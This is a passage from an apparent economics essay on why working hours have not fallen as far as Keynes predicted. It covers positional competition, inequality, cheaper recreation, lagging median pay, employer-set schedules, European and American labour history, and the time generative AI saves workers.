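Productivity growth makes society as a whole richer without anyone having to lose, so the income effect does not cancel out as it does with redistribution. It also reaches many people at once, so their response could be larger or smaller than a lottery winner's. Free time may be worth more when friends and relatives have it too, and employers who would refuse one person a four-day week might grant it if the whole staff asked.

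Boppart and Krusell sketch a version of their theory in which the burden of work depends on average consumption in society, not the household's own. A worker whose pay alone rises then does not cut her hours, but everyone works less when all pay rises together. This would reconcile falling hours over time with long hours among the well paid, and it would mean that lottery studies underestimate the response to general growth. They admit that this assumption is rather ad hoc. Comparisons with other people could equally work in the opposite direction. A lottery winner can take some of her prize as free time and still live better than her neighbours, whereas a worker who takes her share of economic growth as free time will fall behind neighbours who take theirs as pay.

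## Why people keep wanting more goods

People have lost interest in extra goods more slowly than Keynes expected. One likely reason is that economic growth keeps bringing new things to want, and another is that people judge what they have by what others have. Cheaper and better entertainment, however, has made leisure more appealing.

### New goods and costly services

In theory, an American household content with the average living standard of 1947 could cut its spending by more than three quarters, or by about five sixths if it accepted the 1929 standard. If consumption grew at a steady rate after 1947, returning to the 1970 standard would mean cutting spending by nearly two thirds, so someone who now works 40 hours a week could work 14 or 15.

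Few households could live at a 1930 standard today. Nobody sells the medicine of 1930 at 1930 prices, and the parents of a sick child would not want it. The price of a small house built in 1930 depends on what buyers today will pay for the land. Other goods became necessary because most people bought them. Where employers and shops assume that everyone has a car and a phone, living without them is harder than it was when few people had either.

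Services also limit how far people can cut their hours. Suppose a household works 40 hours a week and spends a quarter of its pay on services such as teaching and nursing. Wages then rise sixfold relative to the price of manufactured goods, but a lesson takes as much of a teacher's time as before, and teachers' pay rises with everyone else's. The household can now earn its old basket of goods in 5 hours instead of 30, but it still needs 10 hours' pay for the services. It must work 15 hours to live as before, when six or seven would be enough if services had fallen in price as much as goods.

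If this is why people keep working, hours should fall slowly even in countries where incomes are fairly equal. Hours should fall faster if AI makes teaching and medical care cheap than if it mostly makes gadgets cheap.

*Varieties of the rat race* (Behringer, Gonzalez Granda and van Treeck, 2022) uses a long-running American poll to gauge how needs have grown. The poll asks for the smallest income a family of four needs to get along in the local community. In 1950 the average answer was 68% of the median income for such a family. By 1980 it had fallen to 53%, and the average worker was working about 200 fewer hours a year. Over those thirty years, Americans behaved somewhat as Keynes expected. The answer then rose, to more than 70% of the median in recent years, and hours per worker stopped falling.

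New inventions alone do not explain this reversal, since they kept appearing through the 1970s. Slower growth in median income accounts for some of the rise in the percentage, but the amount that families said they needed also grew quickly in real terms. Behringer and colleagues suspect that families were trying to keep up with the rich, whose incomes grew faster than everyone else's after 1980. More expensive housing, medicine and education would also have raised the amount families said they needed.

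A small experiment shows which kinds of spending people would give up free time for. Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, asked 154 students at a German university to imagine a future relative who earned €26,000 a year for a 35-hour week. The students chose whether the relative would get €4,000 more a year or work five fewer hours a week. In one version, the choice applied equally to all the relative's peers, so nobody could get ahead. Only 36% of those with a preference chose the money. But when Obst specified what the money was for, 85% chose it for children's education, 80% for a private pension and 64% for health, compared with 28% for consumer electronics and 16% for jewellery.

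These students seem to have had enough gadgets but still wanted more security. Their choices were hypothetical, and trainee teachers and other social science students may value education unusually highly. However, international data are consistent with their choices. Behringer and colleagues found shorter working hours in countries whose governments provide more services in kind, such as schooling and child care, but no such link for cash benefits. Other lasting differences between countries, such as attitudes to women's employment, could explain this pattern.

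### Positional goods and the status race

Education and housing are also hard to classify as simple needs. According to *Getting out of the rat race*, an article from the economics institute INET, richer households largely determine what counts as a good school or a good place to live. Economists call a good positional if people value it partly because others have less of it. A house near the best school in town is an example, since only a few families can live there however rich the town becomes.

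Competition for such goods can keep people at work even when they would all prefer more free time. For example, two households might each work 40 hours a week at $20 an hour. Each values ten more free hours at $250 a week and would lose $200 in pay, so cutting its week to 30 hours would be worth $50. But both also want the same house, which will go to the household with more money. Each household values having more money than the other at $100 a week, and would lose the same amount by having less. The table shows one household's weekly gain or loss compared with both working 40 hours.

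| Its own choice | If the other household works 40 hours | If the other household works 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Work 40 hours | $0 | +$100 |
| Work 30 hours | −$50 | +$50 |

Each household is better off working 40 hours, whatever the other does. Both therefore work 40 hours, although each would be $50 better off if both worked 30. Since both work more, neither gains an advantage in getting the house, and their extra earnings may only drive up its price. If a household stood to gain less than $50 by getting ahead and lose less than $50 by falling behind, it would work 30 hours whatever the other did.

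*Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that this kind of spending imposes large economic costs on other people, who cannot easily avoid them. It proposes a remedy similar to pollution charges.

Obst designed the experiment to detect this trap. In the second version, each student chose only for the relative, knowing that half of the relative's peers had taken the money and the other half had taken the shorter week. Taking the shorter week now meant earning less than the average peer. The share choosing the money rose from 36% to 47%. Among students whose answers to a separate question showed that they cared about rank, it rose from 29% to 50%. Among the others, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

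Comparison with others changed some decisions, but even then slightly more than half chose the time over the money. The effect did not follow the pattern that a desire to show off would suggest. Rank mattered when the money was for clothing, food, children's education or health, but not when it was for jewellery or travel, and students' ratings of how visible each purchase was did not predict the effect.

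The race to keep up with others also requires people to compare goods more than they compare free time. If people envied a neighbour's long holiday as much as a neighbour's new car, the pressure to take more time off could offset the pressure to earn more. *Is More Always Better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998) asked people to choose between imaginary worlds with the same prices. They could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the lower income that put them ahead. In similar questions about other things people might want, relative position mattered least for holiday time.

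Larger and later surveys show a narrower gap. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany to make such choices. 33% preferred a lower income that was higher than other people's, and 25% preferred less leisure that was still more than other people had. The true gap may be wider, because some people chose the larger income out of need, and some chose the longer hours because they believed in hard work, regardless of how much others worked. But in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) found that people also care about how their holidays compare with other people's, and about the absolute quality of their cars and homes.

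Answers to such questions are also hard to trust in general, because people who choose between imaginary worlds give up no real money or time. They may also assume things the researcher did not intend. Most people earn their income by working, so a respondent who imagines richer neighbours may also imagine them working longer. *What motivates positional concerns for income?* identifies this problem and reports that participants were more inclined to follow others when a question did not separate income from leisure. The surveys make it likely that many people care about relative income, but they are a poor guide to how many hours people work because of it.

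### Inequality and hours across countries

Data on actual hours avoid the problems of hypothetical questions. Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, started from the view of the economist Thorstein Veblen that people try to copy the spending of the rich. In their model, a worker's satisfaction depends on her own consumption minus a fraction v of what the rich consume. If her wage is 1, she works

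h = 1/δ + v·w_r·h_r

hours, where δ (delta) measures the burden of an hour's work, and w_r and h_r are the wage and the hours of the rich. Suppose that without comparisons everyone would work 30 hours, that the rich earn twice her wage, and that v is 0.1. The rich then consume as much as she could earn in 60 hours, so she works 30 + 6 = 36 hours. If their wage rises to three times hers, she works 39. If all wages double together, her hours do not change, because only the ratio matters.

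The model therefore predicts that people work longer hours in more unequal countries, and that hours rise when inequality grows. With five such workers for every rich person, total satisfaction in the model is highest if the rich cut their week to 15 hours, which would lead the others to choose 33. Bowles and Park conclude that a tax aimed at the spending of the rich would address the problem better than a flat tax on all consumption.

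They tested the prediction on ten rich countries from 1963 to 1998. They measured inequality by comparing the earnings of someone a tenth of the way from the top with those of someone in the middle. After allowing for wages, national income, unemployment, union membership and lasting differences between countries, they found that a typical increase in inequality (one standard deviation) went with 3.4% more working hours, or about 60 hours a year. Taken literally, their estimate implies that inequality explained 59% of the gap between American and Swedish hours in 1992.

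This does not prove that inequality lengthens the working week. Long hours might change the distribution of earnings, and Bowles and Park could not find a source of variation in inequality that was clearly independent of hours. They got nearly the same result when they used the previous year's inequality, which makes reverse causation less likely but does not rule it out.

The economists Linda Bell and Richard Freeman offer another explanation, which does not depend on envy. Where pay is more unequal, a promotion brings a bigger raise, so people have more reason to work late to win one. Bowles and Park reply that differences in average pay between industries also predict hours, even though an employer cannot use those differences to reward its own workers. This is a good objection, but it shows only that promotions are not the whole explanation.

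Later studies, with more countries and more recent data, confirm the correlation. Behringer and colleagues found that in 18 countries from 1983 to 2019, hours rose by 1.7% when the top 1% of households' share of income rose by ten percentage points. *Rising Income Inequality and Longer Work Hours* (Liu, Sommet and Du, 2025) covered up to sixty years of data and found that a one-tenth increase in the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, predicted 60 more hours of work a year.

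The studies disagree about who works longer when inequality rises, which matters for explaining why. Behringer and colleagues point to the well paid, who can still hope to catch up with the very rich. In the United States, average weekly hours rise from 27 in the lowest-paid tenth of workers to 38 in the highest-paid tenth, while in more equal Sweden they stay near 30 throughout. But Liu and colleagues, who followed 33,083 Americans over several decades, found the strongest response among people on low incomes (Dolan, 2026, *Rising income inequality predicts longer work hours globally, new research finds*). Women worked more as inequality rose in their state, and men slightly less. In China, rising inequality in a province predicted longer hours only for people registered as urban residents, who are generally better off. Poor Americans may have been short of money rather than anxious about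 status, and none of the data sets included a direct measure of status anxiety.

Even if the correlation is entirely causal, it is too small to explain why Keynes was wrong. A rise of ten percentage points in the top 1% share is very large, but it is associated with only a 1.7% increase in working hours, or about 40 minutes in a 40-hour week. Inequality may help explain why Americans work more than Swedes, but even Swedes work about twice as long as Keynes suggested.

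### Cheaper recreation

While people found new goods to want, recreation also became better and cheaper. In 1919 a ticket to a silent film cost about as much, after inflation, as a month of unlimited streaming does now. *Cheap Thrills* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2020) estimates that recreation in the United States has become about 60% cheaper relative to other goods since 1901. If enjoyment requires both time and things to do, cheaper recreation makes an hour off more attractive, which should lead people to work less.

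Kopytov and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing growth rates across 41 countries. When recreation prices fell one percentage point faster per year, hours per person fell about 0.24 points faster. Recreation became 1.48% cheaper each year in the average country, which implies a fall in hours of 0.36% a year. Wages grew by 2.45% a year, and each percentage point of wage growth had an estimated effect of reducing hours by 0.44%, which implies a fall of 1.08% a year. On these figures, cheaper recreation accounts for a quarter of the combined effect on hours.

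Together, however, the two effects should have cut hours by 1.4% a year, over four times the actual 0.32%. Kopytov and colleagues attribute much of the difference to women taking paid jobs, which appears in their equations only as an unexplained constant. Because that constant is so large, the exact split between the effects of wages and recreation prices is uncertain. The estimates fit better for American men, whose typical pay hardly grew after 1979. Cheaper recreation would explain about 70% of the fall in their hours.

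Older estimates of how much cheaper recreation reduced working hours in the United States range widely. John Owen attributed a quarter of the decline between 1900 and 1961 to it, while Guillaume Vandenbroucke attributed only 7% of the decline between 1900 and 1950 to it. If Owen's estimate is right, people's taste for free time is weaker than one would infer from the long decline in hours. Removing the effect of cheaper recreation would shrink the elasticity that fits this decline from −0.2 to about −0.15.

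Cheap recreation may also explain why less educated Americans gained leisure after 1985 while the more educated did not. The less educated spend more of their recreation budget on audio and video equipment, which became much cheaper, while the more educated spend more on lessons, club memberships and admissions, which did not. Kopytov and colleagues found the same link between recreation prices and work hours when they compared groups of Americans by age, education and place. For this comparison, they used national price and industry trends to reduce the risk that local work hours were driving prices or wages.

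### Computer games and free entertainment

*Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, by Aguiar, Hurst and two other economists, is the closest study of one new kind of leisure, recreational computing. Between 2004–07 and 2014–17, American men aged 21 to 30 increased the time they spent on games and other recreational computing by 60%, or 2.7 hours a week. They might have played more because they had lost work and had time to fill, or because games and computers had improved. To separate the two effects, the economists looked at how men in different states and industries used additional free time, for instance after the 2008 financial crisis. When young men's total leisure rose by 1%, their computer time rose by about 2.5%. On that basis, the economists attributed 22 percentage points of the 60% increase to extra leisure and the other 38 to better games and computers.

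*Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* estimates that better computer leisure reduced young men's working hours by 2.2%, or about 50 minutes a week, which is nearly half of the fall in their paid work over the period. It found no effect on older men and a much smaller one on women. These estimates depend on assumptions about how readily people change their hours and how much they mind losing the pay. In an earlier draft, the effect was about half as large for men who spend everything they earn as for men whose spending does not depend on their own earnings. Many young men are closer to the second group than one might expect. In 2015, 67% of those without a job lived with a parent or close relative, compared with 46% in 2000.

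Much modern entertainment costs its users nothing except time, because advertisers pay for it. Rachel (2022), in *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change*, models a household whose satisfaction is

log c + M^ζ(1−h)

where c is consumption, h is the share of available time spent working, and M is the number of free products such as television channels and websites. The parameter ζ (zeta) measures how much people enjoy variety. If wages are the household's only income, it works until h = 1/M^ζ. Wages have dropped out, because in this model their income and substitution effects cancel. Hours fall only because leisure gets better, and if M^ζ rises by 0.4% a year, they fall by about 0.4% a year, as they did historically.

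The model shows that free entertainment could have produced the whole decline in hours, but not that it did. It also suggests that free entertainment slows productivity growth, because people who invent ways to hold attention are not inventing better machines or medicines. In an illustrative calculation, Rachel finds that this could account for up to half of the slowdown in a broad measure of productivity growth over seventy years. Platforms earn money from advertisers rather than from users' enjoyment, so they have no reason to provide the amount or kind of entertainment that would benefit users most.

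### AI entertainment and companionship

AI systems that produce films, games or conversation on request could make free time more enjoyable. Evidence from recreation prices and computer games supports the modest claim that better entertainment draws some people away from work. Whether AI companions would do the same is conjecture. An always-available companion might make time alone more pleasant and a shorter week more appealing. It might equally replace television or evenings with friends and leave working hours unchanged. Young men's computer time grew by more than their total leisure did, so they must have cut back on other leisure as well as on work.

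Entertainment can also increase the desire for goods. Bowles and Park cite research by the economist Juliet Schor, who found that Americans who watched more television saved less than otherwise similar people. Advertising or the sight of wealthier lives on screen may explain this. An AI companion that earns its developer money by recommending products could have the same effect, giving its users a reason to keep working.

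## Whether workers receive the gains and can choose shorter hours

Workers can take productivity gains as free time only if the gains raise their pay and their employers let them give up some of that pay for a shorter week. Keynes said almost nothing about either condition. In the United States, typical pay has grown much more slowly than productivity since the 1970s, and few employees can set their own hours. These facts explain only part of the difference between a forty-hour week and the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted.

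### Friedman on typical incomes

The economist Benjamin Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, argues that Keynes misjudged working hours because he overlooked how unevenly people would share the extra income. The average American full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. Then it stopped falling, and was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012. Growth in median family income slowed at about the same time, from 2.8% a year after inflation between 1947 and 1973 to 0.6% a year between 1973 and 2007. Over the hundred years of Keynes's forecast, output per person was on course to rise eightfold, whereas median income at its average postwar pace would rise about three and a half times.

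Friedman uses the timing to reject other explanations. Work became less exhausting as people moved from farms to offices, but that shift was well under way before the 1970s. The growing variety of goods could explain the halt only if variety had begun to grow faster just as income growth slowed, and nobody has shown that this happened.

The same test counts against part of Friedman's account. Median income still rose a little after 1973, so the working week should have kept shrinking slowly. Friedman attributes the lack of change to habit, comparison with neighbours, and new necessities such as cars and telephones. But these influences also existed before 1973, while the week was still shrinking, so they do not easily explain why it stopped.

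His wage figures are stronger evidence. In 2013 dollars, the average hourly wage of nonsupervisory workers rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, then fell to $20.13 by 2013. At the historical elasticity of −0.2, that 5% fall would have lengthened the workweek by only about 1%. The argument depends on whether typical pay really did so badly.

### The gap between American pay and productivity

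The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute (EPI) publishes the best-known comparison of productivity and pay. According to EPI's *The widening productivity-pay gap*, American output per hour rose by 96% between late 1979 and the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay and benefits rose by 33% for production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about 80% of private-sector employees.

Scott Winship (2024) objects in *Understanding Trends in Worker Pay over the Past 50 years* that EPI compares the output of the whole economy with the pay of only some of its workers. Total output includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which no employee produces. When he compares pay and productivity in the same businesses and adjusts both for the same price changes, average hourly pay in 2022 was 3.9 times its 1948 level and productivity was 4.1 times. But that average includes high earners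 such as executives and surgeons. By his own figures, the median worker's pay has risen by 50% since 1973, while productivity has risen by 111%.

The result also depends on which prices are used to adjust pay for inflation. Winship uses the prices of what American firms sell, which is the right way to test whether firms pay workers in line with what they produce. But someone choosing between more goods and more free time cares about what her wage will buy, which depends on consumer prices. Using those prices, Stansbury and Summers (2017) found in *Productivity and Pay* that median pay rose by 11% between 1973 and 2016, while productivity rose by 75%.

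The table shows what each estimate implies for a 39-hour week if the elasticity stayed at −0.2.

| Change in hourly pay | Implied working week |
|---|---|
| −5% (Friedman's wage series, 1973–2013) | 39.4 hours |
| +11% (Stansbury and Summers, median, 1973–2016) | 38.2 hours |
| +50% (Winship, median, 1973–2022) | 36.0 hours |
| +75% (if the median had matched productivity in Stansbury and Summers) | 34.9 hours |
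| +111% (if the median had matched productivity in Winship) | 33.6 hours |

On either set of figures, the lag in median pay added two or three hours to the working week. Without it, Americans would have gained the equivalent of about three weeks of holiday a year, but they would still have been working more than twice as long as Keynes suggested.

People whose pay did rise also don't fit Friedman's account. Median hourly pay rose by 68% for women aged 25 to 54 and by 16% for men, according to Winship. Yet it was women who took on more paid work, partly because housework had shrunk. Peter Kuhn and Fernando Lozano found that very long working weeks became more common among American men after 1980, mostly among the highly educated and well paid. *When Median Take-Home Pay Packets Only Rise Once a Generation* (DeLong, 2026) quotes Ernie Tedeschi, who dates the good years for typical wages to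 1996–2000 and 2015–22. Hours did not visibly fall in those years either, although these periods were short and employers were eager for more labour.

Economists disagree about why typical pay fell behind productivity. EPI blames policy, including weaker unions, a lower minimum wage and governments that tolerated unemployment. Winship thinks productivity itself became more unequal among workers. *Has Worker Pay Kept Up with Productivity Growth* (Conversable Economist, 2024) summarises the evidence, including a widening gap between the most and least productive firms. But nobody measures the productivity of individual workers, so Winship has to infer it from data on firms and industries.

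Friedman, like most economists, puts more weight on technology that favours some skills over others. Stansbury and Summers found little sign that pay fell behind faster when productivity grew faster, as it should have if technology were the only cause. In their data, when productivity grew one percentage point faster, median pay grew 0.7 to 1 point faster. They conclude that productivity still raises typical pay while other forces hold it down. EPI replies that measuring unemployment slightly differently considerably weakens some of these results. If Stansbury and Summers are right, slower productivity growth also slowed pay growth. EIG's *The American Worker* (2024) reports that productivity grew over 50% faster between 1950 and 1980 than it has since.

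The latest figures are worse for workers. The labour share is the fraction of income paid to people for their work. In American business outside farming, it fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.9% in the following quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year to that quarter, output per hour rose by 2.2% and hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1%. Workers did not receive the gain as time either, since the average private-sector week has stayed at around 34 hours, as the job site's research arm Indeed Hiring Lab notes. (This figure is lower than Friedman's because it comes from payroll records, which count part-time and second jobs separately.)

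A different measure, which covers the whole economy but counts only employees, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of American income. A burst of consumer inflation in the spring explains much of the recent drop in real pay, so the last few quarters may exaggerate the trend.

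### Why employers set the hours

Even a worker whose pay rises can rarely choose to give up some of it for a shorter week. One reason is that some costs depend on the number of employees rather than on their hours. Suppose an employee produces $30 of value an hour, and her training, health insurance and administration cost $10,000 a year however long she works. Her employer can afford to pay her $25 an hour if she works 2,000 hours a year, but only $20 if she works 1,000. At those rates, halving her hours would cut her annual pay by 60%, from $50,000 to $20,000.

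Coordination is another reason. A production line needs all its workers at once, and a client wants the lawyer who already knows the case. Employers therefore tend to set one schedule for everybody, so someone who wants different hours has to find a different job.

In some professions, which the economist Claudia Goldin calls "greedy", pay per hour also rises with hours. *Women Did Everything Right. Then Work Got 'Greedy.'* (Miller 2019) describes a couple who both joined big law firms, the kind that pay partners more than a million dollars a year. Ten years later, the wife was working 21 hours a week as a lawyer for New York City. Goldin contrasts greedy jobs with pharmacy, where shared records and standard products let one pharmacist take over from another, and part-timers earn nearly as much per hour as full-timers. Youngjoo Cha and Kim Weeden found that Americans who worked fifty hours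 or more a week once earned less per hour than similar full-time workers, but earned more by the 2000s.

Employers may also treat long hours as a sign of commitment. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) studies this in large law firms. Partners there share the firm's income, so each wants colleagues who will keep working hard after promotion. Partners cannot directly observe which associates (junior lawyers) mind hard work least, so they look at the hours each has billed to clients.

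Suppose promotion is worth $50,000 to every associate, and some would give up $50 to avoid an extra hour of work while others would give up $100. The second group would work up to 500 extra hours to be promoted. To screen them out, a firm has to require slightly more than 500, so each associate in the first group bears a burden equivalent to about $25,000 just to show that they mind long hours less. A firm that required fewer hours would attract the associates whom partners least want to share income with, so no firm wants to be the first to cut hours.

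Landers and colleagues found support for this theory in data from two large law firms. Most of the associates they surveyed would have preferred shorter hours at the same pay to a raise. Two law firms cannot represent the whole labour market, but the same reasoning applies wherever managers promote people without knowing how hard they will work later.

Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and two colleagues (2023) inferred the hours that workers in Washington State wanted from the jobs they moved to. Workers had little say over their hours with a given employer, and their actual hours differed from their ideal by about 15% on average. They would have needed a 12% higher wage to be as well off as in a job with ideal hours. Hours were typically too short, especially for the low-paid, so workers' lack of control over their hours does not mean that most work longer than they would like.

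The study therefore supports the claim that people cannot choose their hours, but not the claim that this is why they have less leisure than expected. If all employers let them choose, many lawyers would work less, but many shop assistants would work more.

### Does competition force firms to keep hours long?

Dasdan claims more broadly that competition prevents any single employer from turning higher productivity into shorter hours. In Dasdan's model, a firm whose productivity rises can either cut hours and maintain output, or keep hours the same and produce more. Total market revenue is fixed, and each firm's share of it equals its share of output.

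Suppose ten equal firms share a fixed revenue of $100 million, each spends $6 million on labour, and productivity rises by 25%. Each firm can either cut hours by a fifth and produce the same output, which saves $1.2 million, or keep the same hours and expand. If the other nine cut hours, a firm that expands raises its market share from 10% to 12.2% and brings in an extra $2.2 million. If the other nine expand, cutting hours would reduce its revenue to $8.2 million, so expanding is worth $1.8 million. A firm therefore earns more by expanding, whatever the others do. But when all ten expand, their shares stay at 10% and each earns $4 million after labour costs, compared with $5.2 million if all ten cut hours.

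Dasdan has to assume that expanding brings in more revenue than the extra labour costs. This is a mild assumption in this example, since it holds if labour costs are less than about 92% of a firm's revenue. With only two firms, the limit would be 56%.

The treatment of wages is a more serious problem. Dasdan assumes that firms save money when they cut hours and that workers keep their full weekly pay, but both cannot be true. If weekly pay stays the same, the firms save nothing and gain nothing from acting together. If hourly pay stays the same, workers lose a fifth of their pay and benefit only if they value the extra time more than the lost pay. Dasdan also leaves out consumers. When all ten firms produce 25% more for the same total revenue, prices fall by 20%, and a worker's unchanged wage buys 25% more. The model gives no value to taking the productivity gain as extra goods, and its finding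 that shorter hours are better depends on that omission.

Competition limits how much a firm can give its workers, but it does not dictate whether they receive it as time or money. Firms also compete for staff, so if workers wanted time more than money, an employer could offer four-fifths of the hours for four-fifths of the pay and have its pick of applicants. Its hourly labour costs would be no higher than its rivals', apart from the fixed costs of each employee. Competition does prevent a firm from shortening hours with no loss of weekly pay while rivals use the same technology to cut prices. In the example, such a firm's labour costs per unit would be 25% higher than its rivals'.

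### Taxes, unions and shorter hours in Europe

Western Europeans have much the same technology as Americans but have taken far more of their productivity gains as free time. According to figures the economist Edward Prescott published in 2004, French workers produced 10% more per hour than Americans in the mid-1990s. But working-age people in France worked 32% fewer hours on average, so output per person was 26% lower. In the early 1970s, the French and the Germans had worked slightly more than Americans.

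Prescott attributes the change to taxes. In this model, a person has 100 usable hours a week and works

h = 100 × L / (L + a(c/y)/(1−τ))

of them, where L is labour's share of income (0.68), a is the weight people give to free time (1.54), c/y is consumption as a share of output, and τ is the combined tax rate on an extra hour's earnings and the spending they pay for. For the United States, c/y was 0.81 and τ was 40%, which gives 24.6 hours. For Germany, with 0.74 and 59%, it gives about 19.5. The actual figures were 25.9 and 19.3. Everyone in the model has the same tastes, so no difference in culture is needed to explain the gap.

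The result depends on two strong assumptions. Prescott assumes that governments return the revenue to households as transfers or services, which cancels the tax's income effect and leaves only the substitution effect. He also assumes that people are extremely flexible about their working hours, with a Frisch elasticity of about 3 at these hours, compared with 0.5 to 1 in most of the earlier examples. The formula does not always fit the data well. It predicts 28 hours for Italy in the early 1970s, but Italians worked 19.

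Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote (2005) argued that people respond far too weakly to taxes for Prescott to be right. They attributed most of the gap to unions and labour regulation. When European industries declined in the 1970s and 1980s, unions demanded shorter hours under the slogan "work less, work all", hoping to share the remaining work among more people. The policy does not seem to have created jobs, but it did give workers more leisure. Americans worked 46 weeks a year and the French 40. Alesina and colleagues suggest that the effect then grew because people enjoy holidays more when others are off too.

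Later evidence weakens Prescott's explanation without eliminating it. Isabel Martínez, Emmanuel Saez and Michael Siegenthaler found that earnings hardly responded, with an elasticity of 0.025, when Swiss cantons left a year or two of income untaxed while changing their tax systems. Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent pointed out that if people adjusted their work as readily as Prescott assumes, Europe's generous unemployment benefits would have led Europeans to work far less than they do. Scandinavians have high employment despite high taxes, perhaps because their governments spend much of the money on child care, which makes it easier to work.

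Defenders of the tax explanation can reply that a Swiss employee could not easily change her hours for just one year, because her employer set them. A permanent tax on everyone might lead employers to change the standard hours they offer. This is plausible, but it implies that institutions affect how much people work.

The makeup of the gap in hours also supports Alesina and colleagues' explanation. Alexander Bick, Bettina Brüggemann and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2019) compared 18 European countries with the United States and found that Europeans work 19% fewer hours. Working fewer weeks a year accounts for a third to a half of the difference. Collective agreements and laws set paid holidays for everybody, whereas people responding only to taxes should be just as likely to reduce their weekly hours. But countries with strong unions also tend to have high taxes, and voters who like long holidays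 may choose both, so comparisons between countries cannot show how much each contributed.

### How Americans won the eight-hour day and the forty-hour week

Americans once shortened their hours by methods like Europe's. In 1868 Congress granted federal labourers an eight-hour day, but most private employers ignored demands for one. On 1 May 1886 more than 300,000 workers went on strike for it. A few days later someone threw a bomb at police at a rally in Chicago's Haymarket, and many strikers lost their gains in the backlash. Railway workers won an eight-hour law in 1916 by threatening to stop the country's trains. Steel employers defeated a strike in 1919, and steelworkers continued to work twelve-hour shifts until 1923.

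Dasdan cites this history as proof that hours fell mainly because of unions and laws. The largest change does not fit that account well. Between 1909 and 1919, the share of factory workers with a week of 48 hours or less rose from about 8% to nearly half. Robert Whaples compared cities and attributed most of the change to a wartime boom that raised wages while immigration collapsed, with smaller roles for unions and laws. A labour shortage makes workers richer and makes it harder for employers to refuse their demands, so it is difficult to tell how much of the change came from workers wanting shorter hours and how much from their greater power to get them. The boom does at least show that workers used some of their new bargaining power to get shorter hours as well as higher pay.

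During the Depression, the aim of shorter hours changed from rest to spreading work. In April 1933, with about a quarter of the labour force unemployed, the Senate voted 53 to 30 for a bill by Hugo Black of Alabama. It would have barred from interstate trade any goods made by people working more than six hours a day or five days a week. The main union federation backed it, and employers fought it. The bill did not protect weekly pay, so many workers could have earned less instead of sharing in rising productivity. President Roosevelt's administration replaced it with a system of industry codes, most of which allowed a forty-hour week, and the Supreme Court struck that system down in 1935.

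The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 was milder. It required employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate after 44 hours a week, a threshold that fell to 40 by 1940, but it did not ban longer weeks. It initially covered only about a fifth of workers. The average factory week in 1938 was already about 36 hours because of the slump, so the act did more to stop long hours from returning than to shorten the existing week.

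In theory, an employer could offset the cost of overtime by cutting the basic hourly rate. A worker who earned $480 for 48 hours at $10 an hour would still earn $480 if her basic rate fell to $9.23 and she received $13.85 for each of the last eight hours. But an employer could not do this to workers already at the minimum wage, which the Fair Labor Standards Act introduced along with the overtime rule. Dora Costa found that the act reduced long hours, and more so in the low-wage South, where the minimum wage left employers less room to cut basic rates. Equitable Growth's *Overworked America* (2016) describes the act as the one federal law that sets the rules for work schedules.

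### Kellogg's six-hour day

One large American company tried the thirty-hour week. In December 1930, the cereal maker W. K. Kellogg replaced three eight-hour shifts with four six-hour shifts at the factory in Battle Creek, Michigan, to create jobs for people who had lost work in the Depression. The company soon raised hourly pay by 12.5%, so workers' daily pay was about 16% lower than before, for 25% fewer hours. By 1935, Kellogg reported that costs had fallen so much that the company could pay as much for six hours as it once had for eight.

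Benjamin Hunnicutt, the historian who interviewed the workers, records that the factory went back to eight-hour shifts during the Second World War. In a 1946 vote, 77% of the men and 87% of the women chose to return to six hours. Over the next decade, however, most of the men moved to eight-hour shifts, department by department, for the extra money. Management had also turned against the short day because pensions and insurance made each additional employee more expensive. Many women kept their six-hour shifts for decades longer.

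The vote is strong evidence that ordinary factory workers wanted more free time and would give up pay for it. The later drift to eight hours suggests that many changed their minds as opportunities to earn and spend grew, although management encouraged the change. Kellogg's success in a competitive industry also counts against the idea that competition makes a short week impossible, though a company that dominated its market could afford more than most. The last 530 or so six-hour workers, most of them women, gave up the shift in 1985 after the company threatened to move their jobs elsewhere.

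## What workers do with the time that AI saves them today

Employers usually set the length of the working week, but employees have some say in how they spend it. Suppose generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) saves an office worker an hour. She might produce more, turn to other tasks, relax at her desk or go home early. Her employer might also employ fewer people. Researchers have found signs of most of these outcomes. Their results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different people and measured different things.

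### How much time AI saves

The best American series on time saved comes from a quarterly survey of adults aged 18 to 64. It asks people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* counts everyone else as saving nothing and puts the time saved at 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39% of employed adults were by then using generative AI for work each week, so the average user saved about two hours in a 40-hour week. AI assisted with 6.3% of all working hours, so an hour of work with AI saved roughly 20 minutes.

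A 2.2% time saving is about equal to a normal year of productivity growth. If Americans took a fifth of it as free time, in line with the long-run pattern in rich countries, a 40-hour week would shrink by about ten minutes. If they used all of it to leave work earlier, the average private-sector week would fall by about 45 minutes. That average is still around 34 hours, so workers have probably taken little of the saved time as shorter paid hours, although a ten-minute drop would be hard to notice.

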